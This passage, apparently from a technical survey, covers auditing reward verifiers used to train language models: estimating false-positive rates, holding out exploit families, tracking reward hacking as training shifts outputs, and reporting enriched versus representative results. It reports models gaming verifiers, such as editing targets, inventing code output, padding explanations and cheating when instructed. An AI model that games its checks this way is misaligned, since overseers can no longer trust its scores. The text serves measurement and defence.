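Regression to the mean is easy to confuse with real improvement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains simple questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The five best models in the later evaluation answered 96% to 98% correctly per attempt. Some of this high accuracy may arise because questions were selected on chance errors, but 16 of the 18 models in that evaluation came out after the data collection, so they may also be better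 than the original five.

### Cases used to repair a verifier

An exploit that a developer has used to repair a verifier can't measure how robust the verifier is to other attacks.

The experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how far results on known and new attacks can differ. When Opus 5 received descriptions of publicly documented exploits, its success rate fell from 95% of attempts before the repairs to 5% afterward. When it could read the verifier's code and look for new weaknesses, the rate fell only from 99% to 63%. The repair process had no access to the documented exploits, but most of them stopped working once the researchers moved grading into a separate environment that the agent could not alter.

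An auditor therefore needs exploits that the developer has not used, and should hold them out by family. Suppose there are 200 saved exploits, in ten families of 20 variants each. If the developer repairs the verifier using a random half, the other half will contain near copies from the same families, and a patch that recognises those families will do well on the held-out half. It is much better to repair the verifier using five whole families and test it on the other five.

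The sample size is then closer to five than to 100. Even if the five held-out families were a random sample of all families and the verifier blocked every one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of families that get through would still be 45% (0.55^5 is about 0.05). Any held-out family that the developer later uses for a repair needs a replacement.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separates the two kinds of case in a study of monitors, which are models that look for cheating in records of agents' work. Its scripted test set includes ten records of known exploits and five of "scope padding", a type of exploit held out for testing. It then repeats the held-out test with 25 new records of scope padding and 25 honest records.

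### From an exploit to a rate

An auditor can sometimes connect an exploit to a population rate by describing it as a class that people or software can recognise in other outputs. The calculation is:

share of outputs that are false positives of this kind = share of outputs in the class × share of the class that the verifier accepts

Suppose a tester discovers that an answer matcher accepts a response with several different final answers if any of them matches the key. The developer wants a single answer and counts all such responses as wrong. The auditor looks for these responses in a random sample of outputs, then writes 50 new ones and runs the matcher on them.

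| Quantity | Data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with several final answers | 24 of 3,000 random outputs | 0.80% | 0.54% to 1.19% |
| Share of these that the matcher accepts | 40 of 50 written examples | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| False positives of this kind, as a share of all outputs | Product of the two | 0.64% | 0.41% to 0.96% |

In 100,000 outputs, this kind of false positive would occur about 640 times, with an interval of roughly 410 to 960. Other kinds would add to that number. The 50 examples need to include the ones that the matcher rejects, because if the tester keeps only those it accepts, the second row will be 100% no matter how often the matcher accepts such examples.

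The product is accurate only if the matcher accepts natural members of the class at the same rate as the written ones, which the auditor can check on the 24 natural members in the random sample. Suppose the matcher accepts only 9 of them (38%, with an interval of 21% to 57%), evidently a lower rate than for the written examples. The auditor should then discard the product and use the direct count, 9 of 3,000, which gives 0.30% with an interval of 0.16% to 0.57%. Written examples are most useful when a random sample contains too few natural members to test the verifier on.

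### Using a detector to find the class

If people don't have time to read thousands of outputs, the auditor might use a detector and then estimate how common the class is with the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section. Suppose a detector flags 1.6% of 100,000 outputs. In a separate check, it caught 90 of 100 members of the class and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 other outputs. The corrected share is (0.016 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.67%.

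The interval runs from 0% to about 1.2%. It includes 0% because the detector's false alarm rate could be high enough to explain every flag. Checking 10,000 outputs outside the class, ten times as many, and finding 100 false alarms would narrow the interval to about 0.4% to 0.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms usually cause most of the error when a class is rare, so it recommends checking many outputs outside the class.

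The correction fails if the detector flags too few cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that looked for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It had raised false alarms on 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the researchers set their estimate to zero whenever it flagged a smaller share of pairs than that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a set of conversations in which the detector flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

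More calibration data narrow the interval, but as Crayton observes, the estimate still assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on the target outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs became less reliable on other models' outputs, and many performed close to random guessing. Labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged target outputs avoids the need for this assumption.

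### When found exploits are unlike natural ones

The exploits a tester finds are most likely to differ from natural ones when the tester has information or instructions that the model lacks. After the repairs to Terminal Bench, Opus 5 succeeded in 63% of attacks when it could read the verifier's code and 12% when it had neither the code nor any hints, and it was instructed to cheat in both conditions.

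The frequency of each kind of exploit in a collection can mislead for the same reason. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) classifies 2,243 (62%) of its 3,632 records of cheating by agents as "hollow implementation". The researchers had told the agents to look for shortcuts, so the 62% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents cheat in that way. The categories could still help an auditor decide what to look for in a random sample.

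Gupta and Joshi note that a model can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce the output that triggers it. A model that always writes ordinary sentences may be unable to find an exploit that depends on a long string of meaningless characters. If 3,000 random outputs contain no such string, the rule of three puts the share of outputs with one below about 0.1%. Even a verifier that accepted all of them would then make fewer than about 100 such mistakes in 100,000 outputs from the same distribution.

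## Which outputs are representative while a model is being trained?

An auditor can generalize from a random sample to other outputs from the same distribution, but reinforcement learning changes that distribution at every step by making accepted outputs more likely, whether or not they are correct. An audit set that was representative at the start of training can therefore become unrepresentative even if the verifier and gold labels stay the same.

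### A rare kind of output becomes common

In the running example of 100,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 55% of ordinary outputs, 47% of borderline ones and 81% of exploit-like ones. Training therefore tends to favour the exploit-like outputs, although 90% of them are wrong. Suppose their share grows while the error rates within each stratum and the ratio of ordinary to borderline outputs stay the same.

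| Exploit-like share of outputs | Outputs correct | Outputs accepted | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (original audit) | 54.1% | 54.4% | 4.6% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 10.4% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 50.1% | 56.8% | 17.0% | 85.1% |
| 30% | 41.2% | 62.2% | 38.4% | 63.7% |
| 50% | 32.3% | 67.6% | 54.2% | 45.7% |

The average reward rises while the model gets worse. By the last row, the false positive rate is more than ten times the original 4.6%. The pooled audit of 900 outputs gave 44%, which was far too high at the start and would match the actual rate only by coincidence, once exploit-like outputs made up about 36% of the total.

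The auditor can track part of this change without new gold labels. Let v_k be the share of all outputs that fall in stratum k, and h_k the share of that stratum's outputs that are false positives. Then:

change in the share of outputs that are false positives = Σ h_k · (change in v_k) + Σ (new v_k) · (change in h_k)

Software can count the outputs in each stratum for every batch, and these counts and the old labels are enough to compute the sum on the left. The sum on the right requires fresh gold labels, because the model may have found an exploit that looks like an ordinary output.

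### How quickly error rates can move

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate faults. Because a computer can check every answer, they could measure the verifier's error rates on the 256 outputs from each training step. In effect, they had a new representative set at every step.

One verifier accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every output then earned the reward, so rewards within a group barely differed and the algorithm had little to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving well below the level a correct verifier would have produced. Egashira and colleagues then cut the range in half, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the true value, or only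 below it. This lowered the false positive rate at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because models trained with a one-sided error learn to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Other verifiers accepted any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

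To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive with a perfect verifier. It is negative if those outputs tend to be worse than the others in their groups. In tests with many three-token triggers, common triggers led to collapse if the value was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers tended to die out if the value was negative but could still spread if it was positive. An auditor could estimate the conditional advantage for a known class of exploits by labelling whole groups of outputs.

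False negative rates can change just as much. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate close to 100%, but the rate soon fell as one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

### A leaky test suite that changed little

Those faults were artificial, and a model could exploit any one of them on every problem with a single habit. Zhang studied the natural gaps in a real test suite and found much less change. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in the "leaky" arm and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the "hardened" arm. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks and settings. A rewarded output in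 the leaky arm counted as a false positive if it failed the extra tests.

Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions to each task from the model. A task's leakiness score was the share of solutions that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. This small audit predicted quite well where false positives would occur. Across 216 tasks, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded outputs during training (a value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks in the same order). False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded outputs on the tasks that the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the others.

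Their overall share of rewarded outputs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On tasks kept out of training, the hardened arm finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models showed no growth either in 800-step runs, although only one had enough data to make this convincing.

Zhang argues that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. When a group contains both a correct program and a false positive, the two earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrong one.

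The extra tests were imperfect gold labels. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the main experiment found that 47.6% were actually wrong programs (95% interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons that included extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid inputs and time limits. So only about 7% of rewarded outputs were definitely wrong, and that share did not clearly grow either.

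The experiment gave the model few chances to learn an exploit for a particular task. The published counts imply 16 outputs per training step, in two groups of eight, so each task came up only about three times per run. The initial audit also missed gaps in 74 tasks that outputs from training later exposed. It had typically judged these tasks clean from about 14 accepted solutions each, and finding no false positives among 14 solutions is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 19%.

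Both experiments had many false positives, but Egashira and colleagues' models could earn rewards on every problem by learning one new habit, whereas a wrong program in Zhang's experiment helped on only one task. This difference probably affects whether an audit goes out of date more than the initial error rate does.

### When exploitation has already taken hold

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues started with partly trained models that already exploited the verifier in about a quarter of their outputs. They used two environments. In one, the model solves LeetCode programming problems and can write its own test function, which the grader runs. In the other, taken from *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the usual exploit is to change the target in the solution file. Both environments have a reliable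 second check, but training could use it on only a limited share of the accepted outputs.

Li and colleagues worked out where such a check would have the most effect. If the verifier accepts k of the K outputs in a group, each accepted output has an advantage, in units of the group's standard deviation, of:

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k)]

In a group of 16, an accepted output's normalised advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, 1.68 if four are accepted and 0.25 if 15 are. An undetected exploit therefore has the most influence when few other outputs in its group pass, so Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first. They also set the reward for each caught exploit as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for passing was above it. In a group where all the accepted outputs are exploits, penalising them all this way gives them an equally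 large negative advantage.

The LeetCode runs below all had the same penalty, and those with audits could check 33% of accepted outputs.

| Accepted outputs that received the second check | Exploits as a share of all outputs, last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single outputs | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | Close to 0% |

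The targeted audits worked within about ten steps in all three runs. They used about half as many labels as the random audits, because the verifier accepted fewer outputs once the exploits had disappeared. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups failed in the same way.

Targeted auditing failed when the budget was only 10% of accepted outputs, and it did no better than random auditing when a caught exploit received the same reward as an ordinary failure. The experiments were also limited to 40 steps and to models with three or four billion parameters.

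### Measuring a rate and correcting training need different samples

The targeted sample was good for training but would give a poor estimate of how common exploits were. During the first five LeetCode steps, before the runs had diverged much, 55% to 63% of the outputs in the targeted audits were exploits, compared with 44% to 46% in the random groups. Reporting the higher figure as the exploit rate among all accepted outputs would be an example of spectrum bias. Reweighting could not correct it, because many groups with a lot of accepted outputs had no chance of being selected. To measure the true rate, Li and colleagues ran the second check on every output and kept the resulting labels out of training.

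A sample that is good for measuring a rate can be worse for training. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also tried random checks with inverse-probability weights, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each accepted output had a 28% chance of being checked, and a caught exploit received a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8 to make up for unchecked exploits. This brought exploitation below 1%, but held-out accuracy ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. With a related method that corrected the advantages of whole groups, accuracy ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower.

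Both corrections were unbiased, so the loss of accuracy came from the randomness around their average, although Li and colleagues did not identify which part of that randomness was responsible. Checking every accepted output gives the update that the group correction reproduces on average, and it ended within about two points of the targeted method. In LeetCode, the group correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there had hardly changed even when exploits were widespread.

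An auditor can average hundreds of noisy results before anyone acts on them, but a training algorithm updates the model immediately after each noisy batch, and the updated model then generates the next one. A developer who wants both to measure exploitation and to suppress it should therefore keep a small random sample for measurement and separately choose which outputs to correct.

### Estimating where exploitation is heading

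Random audits can also indicate whether exploitation is about to grow. Moya and colleagues, who proved that the training record alone cannot expose false positives, give an estimator for how their probability changes with the model's parameters:

estimated gradient = (1/n) Σ (1/ρ_i) · ∇ log π(y_i | x_i)

The sum covers the false positives that the audit finds among n outputs. ρ_i is output i's inclusion probability, and ∇ log π(y_i | x_i) is the direction of parameter change that makes that output more likely. If the next training update points broadly the same way as the estimated gradient, false positives are likely to increase, even if they are still rare.

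As in any weighted audit, every accepted output needs a known chance of selection. An audit that finds only two false positives will give a very noisy estimate of the correction's direction. Moya and colleagues warn that a correction that opposes exploitation in the current model may weaken or backfire as the model changes, so the auditor has to keep re-estimating it.

One experiment tested an audit-based correction on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that the model could copy to pass. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with the correction and random audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of answers were correct. Random auditing can therefore work with a suitable correction, at least on a simple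 task.

### Testing the verifier without a model

Another option is to test only the verifier, which doesn't change as the model learns. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task in which a model explains why a computer system allowed or blocked an action. The model must name the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role. The system's rules are simple enough for a program to work out the right features, so every explanation has an exact true score.

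Arunkumar and colleagues constructed explanations of known quality for each of 60 cases, some accurate, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. They gave this "probe grid" to several faulty verifiers, which mostly gave graded scores. They measured the selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations (ties count as half), and the sign of the gap, which shows whether its scores are too high or too low on average.

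One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant ones never lowered the score. It had a selection error of 20.8%, and its scores were too high. When a model was trained with this verifier, it named more and more features, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to between 0.84 and 0.91.

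A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance. It soon gave every output the maximum score, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps. A model judge that had a selection error of 9% and scored slightly low did no measurable harm.

These measurements, together with a short pilot to see how often rewards became identical, indicated what type of failure to expect but not how large it would be. The verifier that rewarded padding reduced the final true score by 0.218 in the original set-up, but by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeats with different models or settings.

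A probe grid is an enriched set, so its selection errors are not error rates for ordinary outputs. It stays valid until somebody changes the verifier, but it covers only the faults its designers thought to include. An auditor can use the grid to decide which strata to watch, and random samples to estimate how common outputs in those strata have become.

### When to redraw the representative set

A low exploitation rate at the start of training does not justify delaying the next audit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode tasks with known loopholes and recorded when exploits first made up at least half of a step's outputs. Some models that began with more exploitation took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem, and it varied between repeated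 runs with identical settings.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs in the same environment. For eight new training set-ups, its forecast of the median step was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. Such a forecast can help plan audits, but waiting for half of all outputs would make the first audit far too late.

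A rough schedule follows from assuming that the odds of a false positive (the share of outputs that are false positives divided by the share that are not) double every d steps. If the last audit put that share at no more than u, and the developer can tolerate a share of t, the next audit is due after this many steps:

d · log₂ [ t(1 − u) / (u(1 − t)) ]

In Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs without audits, exploits grew from 24% of outputs to 53% in about 35 steps, so their odds doubled roughly every 19 steps. The table uses d = 20 and t = 5%. It assumes the last audit found no false positives, so u comes from the rule of three.

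| Random outputs in each audit | Upper limit on the current share | Steps until the next audit | Outputs audited per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 | 6.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 48 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 114 | 26 |

Auditing 3,000 outputs instead of 300 makes the interval only 2.4 times as long, so under exponential growth, frequent small audits use outputs more efficiently than occasional large ones. But the right interval depends heavily on d. In Zhang's experiment there was almost no growth, so the schedule would be wasteful. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, so an interval of 48 steps would be too long.

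The auditor should also redraw the set early if the strata's shares of the outputs shift, which the auditor can detect just by counting the outputs in each stratum. The original audit in the running example estimated that 2.12% of outputs were false positives, with a margin of error of 0.75 percentage points. If exploit-like outputs grew from 1% of the total to 2.1%, that estimate would rise by the full 0.75 points at the old stratum rates.

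Exploits that look like ordinary outputs need a different alarm. In the example, 0.8% of the accepted ordinary outputs were wrong, so a fresh random sample of 300 should contain two or three false positives. The chance of finding seven or more is about 1% if the rate has not changed and about 80% if it has risen to 3%. Seven or more would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a full audit, though over 20 such checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%.

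Moya and colleagues give a bound that requires no assumption about growth. It compares a model with a fixed reference model, which can be the model at the time of the last audit. If the verifier and the prompts stay the same, the share of outputs that are false positives can change by at most √(K/2). K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, and the developer can estimate it without gold labels. To guarantee a change of no more than 5 percentage points, the auditor would have to redraw the set once K exceeded 0.005.

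This bound is usually too cautious to be practical. If the two models differ by an average of 0.001 per token, K is 0.5 for a 500-token answer, and the bound allows the error rate to change by up to 50 points. The bound can show that a very recent audit is still valid, but a large K doesn't mean the error rate has changed.

Auditing about six random outputs at every step requires about as many audits as checking 300 every 48 steps, and it can reveal a sudden rise sooner. But a running average of the last 48 steps lags behind a rising rate. If exploits are still rare and doubling every 20 steps, the average will be only about half their current rate, so the auditor should also look at the most recent labels separately.

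## How should enriched and representative results be reported?

An auditor with both an enriched set and a representative set can publish the two results separately, so that readers don't mistake one for the other. OpenAI tried this with its language models in 2026, and its documents show the benefits and difficulties.

### Two figures for harassment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has separate sections on "challenging prompts" and "representative prompts". OpenAI built the challenging set around real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the harassment conversations, so 17.8% of its responses broke the company's policy.

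For the representative estimate, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy.

Both figures describe how a model behaves, not how often a verifier errs, but they raise the same reporting problem. The first is more than 300 times the second, mostly because the denominators differ. One is a share of difficult conversations about harassment, and the other is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. The second figure is a product:

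share of all turns that violate the policy = share of turns where harassment could arise × share of those turns where the model fails

If harassment could arise in 0.31% of turns, the model would fail in about 18% of those turns, so the challenging set would be no harder than ordinary conversations on the subject. If it could arise in 3% of turns, the model would fail in about 1.9% of those turns, and the challenging set would be roughly nine times as hard. The card does not give the share of turns in which harassment could arise, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between the two figures comes from difficulty and how much from the rarity of the subject.

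The automatic grader that labels the replies is also a verifier, and it makes mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate speech, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In the representative estimate, wrong flags on 0.03% of harmless turns would account for more than half of the 0.056%.

OpenAI calls the representative method "still experimental" and lists several problems with it. The mix of conversations and the company's software for processing them both change over time, and the conditions of a real conversation are hard to recreate. When OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to rewrite replies in its own past conversations, the estimated rates sometimes differed significantly from the real ones. The estimate also leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the true rate of violations to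 be lower.

### Did later system cards keep the practice?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) gave results only for challenging prompts and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) added the first representative estimates, mainly to check that the new model was not much worse than the old one.

The practice continued in July under the name "deployment simulation". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. It also reports that when OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

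Since then, reporting has been mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to that model, covers disallowed content only with challenging prompts. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also used challenging prompts in its main section on unsafe responses. It did use simulation, but to look for misbehaviour in 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

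The estimated harassment rate was 0.047% in the March card, 0.056% in April and 0.0086% in July. OpenAI had changed its simulation method too much to fairly compare the April estimates with later data, so the 85% drop from April to July may not reflect an improvement. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same method, the two models produced about the same amount of disallowed content on average. A report therefore needs to identify the versions of both the measuring procedure and whatever it measures.

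### What medical checklists ask for

Medical journals have dealt with similar omissions for more than twenty years through STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out 30 items that every study of a medical test should report. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items for tests that use AI. Many of the items carry over to verifier audits:

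| Item in the medical checklists | Equivalent in a verifier audit |
|---|---|
| Where, when and on what basis the researchers found participants | Which model, prompts and training steps produced the outputs, with dates |
| Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | The selection rule for each group of outputs |
| Severity of disease in people who have it | How hard the correct outputs are to recognise, for example because of unusual formats |
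| Alternative diagnoses in people without the disease | The kinds of mistake in the wrong outputs |
| Whether those who made the true diagnosis knew the test result | Whether annotators saw the verifier's verdict |
| Treatment of indeterminate and missing results | Timeouts, crashes and outputs that annotators could not judge |
| Variation in accuracy, separating planned analyses from exploratory ones | Results by stratum, stating which strata the auditor chose before labelling |
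| Test results tabulated against true diagnoses | The four counts of right and wrong verdicts |
| Whether the data match the intended-use population (STARD-AI) | Whether the rates apply to the target distribution, and after what weighting |

The last item covers less than it appears to. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should state whether the data represent the expected "distribution of the target condition". A set could have the right proportion of sick people but include only severe cases, so readers also need the items on severity and alternative diagnoses.

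STARD is also not quite enough for an enriched audit. An auditor who randomly drew the same number of outputs from each stratum could truthfully report a "random" series, but readers would still need the inclusion probabilities to reweight the results.

Usher-Smith and colleagues consider it inappropriate to compare a new test's results in a hospital case-control study with those of a national screening programme. Comparing one verifier's results on an enriched set with another's on a random sample is the same mistake.

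### A model report for the running example

Suppose the auditor in the running example labels 300 random outputs from each stratum and gets results close to the expected ones. A short report might begin like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | All 100,000 outputs that the model produced in training from 2 to 8 November 2026 |
| Verifier | Answer matcher, version 2.3, default settings |
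| Meaning of "correct" | The final answer equals the reference answer; the reasoning doesn't count |
| Selection rule | 300 random outputs from each of three strata, which the auditor defined before labelling |
| Gold labels | Two annotators, who did not see the verdicts |
| No verdict | 600 outputs, all ordinary, timed out. They earn no reward in training, so the rates below treat them as rejections. The sample included two, one correct and one wrong |
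| Cases without a weight | 40 saved exploits from earlier runs, in six families. The verifier accepts 31 of them, from four families |

The results by stratum follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Stratum | Inclusion probability | Correct outputs accepted | Recall | Wrong outputs accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 300 | 164 of 167 | 98% (95–99%) | 1 of 133 | 0.8% (0.1–4.1%) |
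| Borderline | 1 in 30 | 107 of 133 | 80% (73–86%) | 33 of 167 | 20% (14–26%) |
| Exploit-like | 3 in 10 | 27 of 30 | 90% (74–97%) | 216 of 270 | 80% (75–84%) |

This table has no row of totals because readers might use them to calculate a pooled rate. The right-hand column below shows the pooled figures, which a real report should leave out.

| Measure | Reweighted to the target distribution | Pooled (leave out) |
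|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.9% (93.7–98.1%) | 90.3% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% (3.6–7.4%) | 43.9% |
| Precision | 96.3% (93.7–97.0%) | 54.4% |

The interval for the reweighted false positive rate extends much further above the estimate than below it, because the estimate for ordinary outputs depends on a single false positive that represents 300 after reweighting. The usual plus-or-minus formula would give an interval of 2.9% to 5.9%, but that upper limit is too low. The intervals in the table instead combine the limits for the separate strata.

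Leaving out the timeouts would raise recall from 96.9% to 97.4%, which would be the better figure for someone who planned to rerun every output that timed out. The 31 accepted exploits appear only as a count because they have no inclusion probabilities.

### Which figure suits which decision?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested how well representative conversations and challenging prompts each predict everyday behaviour. It examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after OpenAI released a new model. Simulation on representative conversations had predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the challenging prompts had predicted it in 7, about as often as expected by chance.

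The comparison favours simulation partly because it leaves out the cases where little changed, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11, and no better on average. A representative set is the right kind of evidence for a rate, but the resulting estimate can still be badly wrong. In the worst case, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of a behaviour that occurred at a rate of 35.2, an error of a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

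A developer who audits a verifier to correct a model's score or estimate the noise in the reward should use the representative or reweighted rates. When errors are random, recall minus the false positive rate sets the strength of the training signal. In the model report, this difference is 92.5 percentage points with the reweighted rates and 46.4 with the pooled rates. A developer who relied on the pooled rates would think that errors had removed about half of the signal, and might replace a fairly good verifier.

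The results by stratum are more useful for planning repairs. Exploit-like outputs have by far the highest false positive rate, but borderline outputs are more common. The weighted estimates are 990 false positives from borderline outputs, 720 from exploit-like outputs and 300 from ordinary ones. Fixing the borderline cases would prevent the most errors this week. The developer might still start with the exploits, since training could make them much more common.

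Adversarial results matter most for a release gate, a condition a verifier must meet before anyone uses it. They can reveal failures too rare for a representative set. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

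A gate based on adversarial cases should specify the attacker and how much effort the attacker makes. For example, the verifier might have to block every known family of exploits, withstand 5,000 queries from a specified attacking model, and still accept at least 95% of a fixed set of correct outputs. A gate such as "a false positive rate below 10% on the adversarial set" would be easy to pass by adding weak attacks to the set.

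Enriched and representative results can disagree. When OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users trying to provoke bad responses about self-harm, 90.1% of its messages followed the policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Experiments with the live product showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI published both findings and said it would investigate the difference. The live experiments are better evidence about typical use, but they don't show that the weakness found in the simulated tests is harmless.

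### Does publishing two figures invite selective quotation?

When there are two sets of results, developers and critics can each quote the figure that supports their case. In OpenAI's harassment results, for example, the score on challenging cases improved from 0.790 for GPT-5.4 to 0.822 for GPT-5.5, while the estimated rate of violations in ordinary use rose from 0.047% to 0.056%. Both changes are small, and the two estimated rates come from different sets of conversations.

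Either an enriched or a representative result can mislead if it is published alone. The widely misquoted 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified came from an audit that covered only selected tasks, and a representative result beside it would have made it harder to misquote. A representative result alone can hide a serious weakness that is still rare.

The auditor can make selective quotation harder by putting both figures and their denominators in one sentence, so that anyone quoting only one figure has to visibly cut the sentence. For example, the report could say, "The verifier accepted an estimated 4.4% of all wrong outputs and 80% of those resembling known exploits, which made up about 2% of wrong outputs."

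Auditors can also report selectively by choosing which result to emphasise after seeing the data. Bossuyt and colleagues added items on study hypotheses, registration and the full protocol to STARD partly to prevent selective reporting and "spin". Before labelling begins, an auditor could publish a dated plan that lists the strata, the selection rule and which figure will be the main one. Strata added later may still be informative, but the report should call them exploratory.

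A voluntary checklist may not improve reporting much. Bossuyt and colleagues cite a mean gain of only 1.4 reported items after the first version of STARD, a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items in the 2015 version. Requiring the checklist may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* found that the share of radiology articles stating whether their patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% (22 of 39) in 2015 to 93% (25 of 27) in 2019, when STARD was mandatory. Other changes during those four years may also have contributed to the increase, and an article that states how patients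 were chosen may still have chosen them poorly.

### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

The two sets can share some gold labels, because a random sample from a known stratum can serve both purposes. Suppose the auditor in the running example can collect 900 labels and divides them between a random sample of all outputs and an extra random sample of exploit-like ones. The margins of error below are calculated from both samples, combined with the proper weights. The last column refers to a fault that affects 10 of the 1,000 exploit-like outputs.

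| Random sample of all outputs | Extra exploit-like outputs | Margin of error for the share of outputs that are false positives | Chance that the audit includes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | ±0.80 points | 9% |
| 600 | 300 | ±0.91 points | 97% |
| 300 | 600 | ±1.28 points | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 900 | No estimate | Practically 100% |

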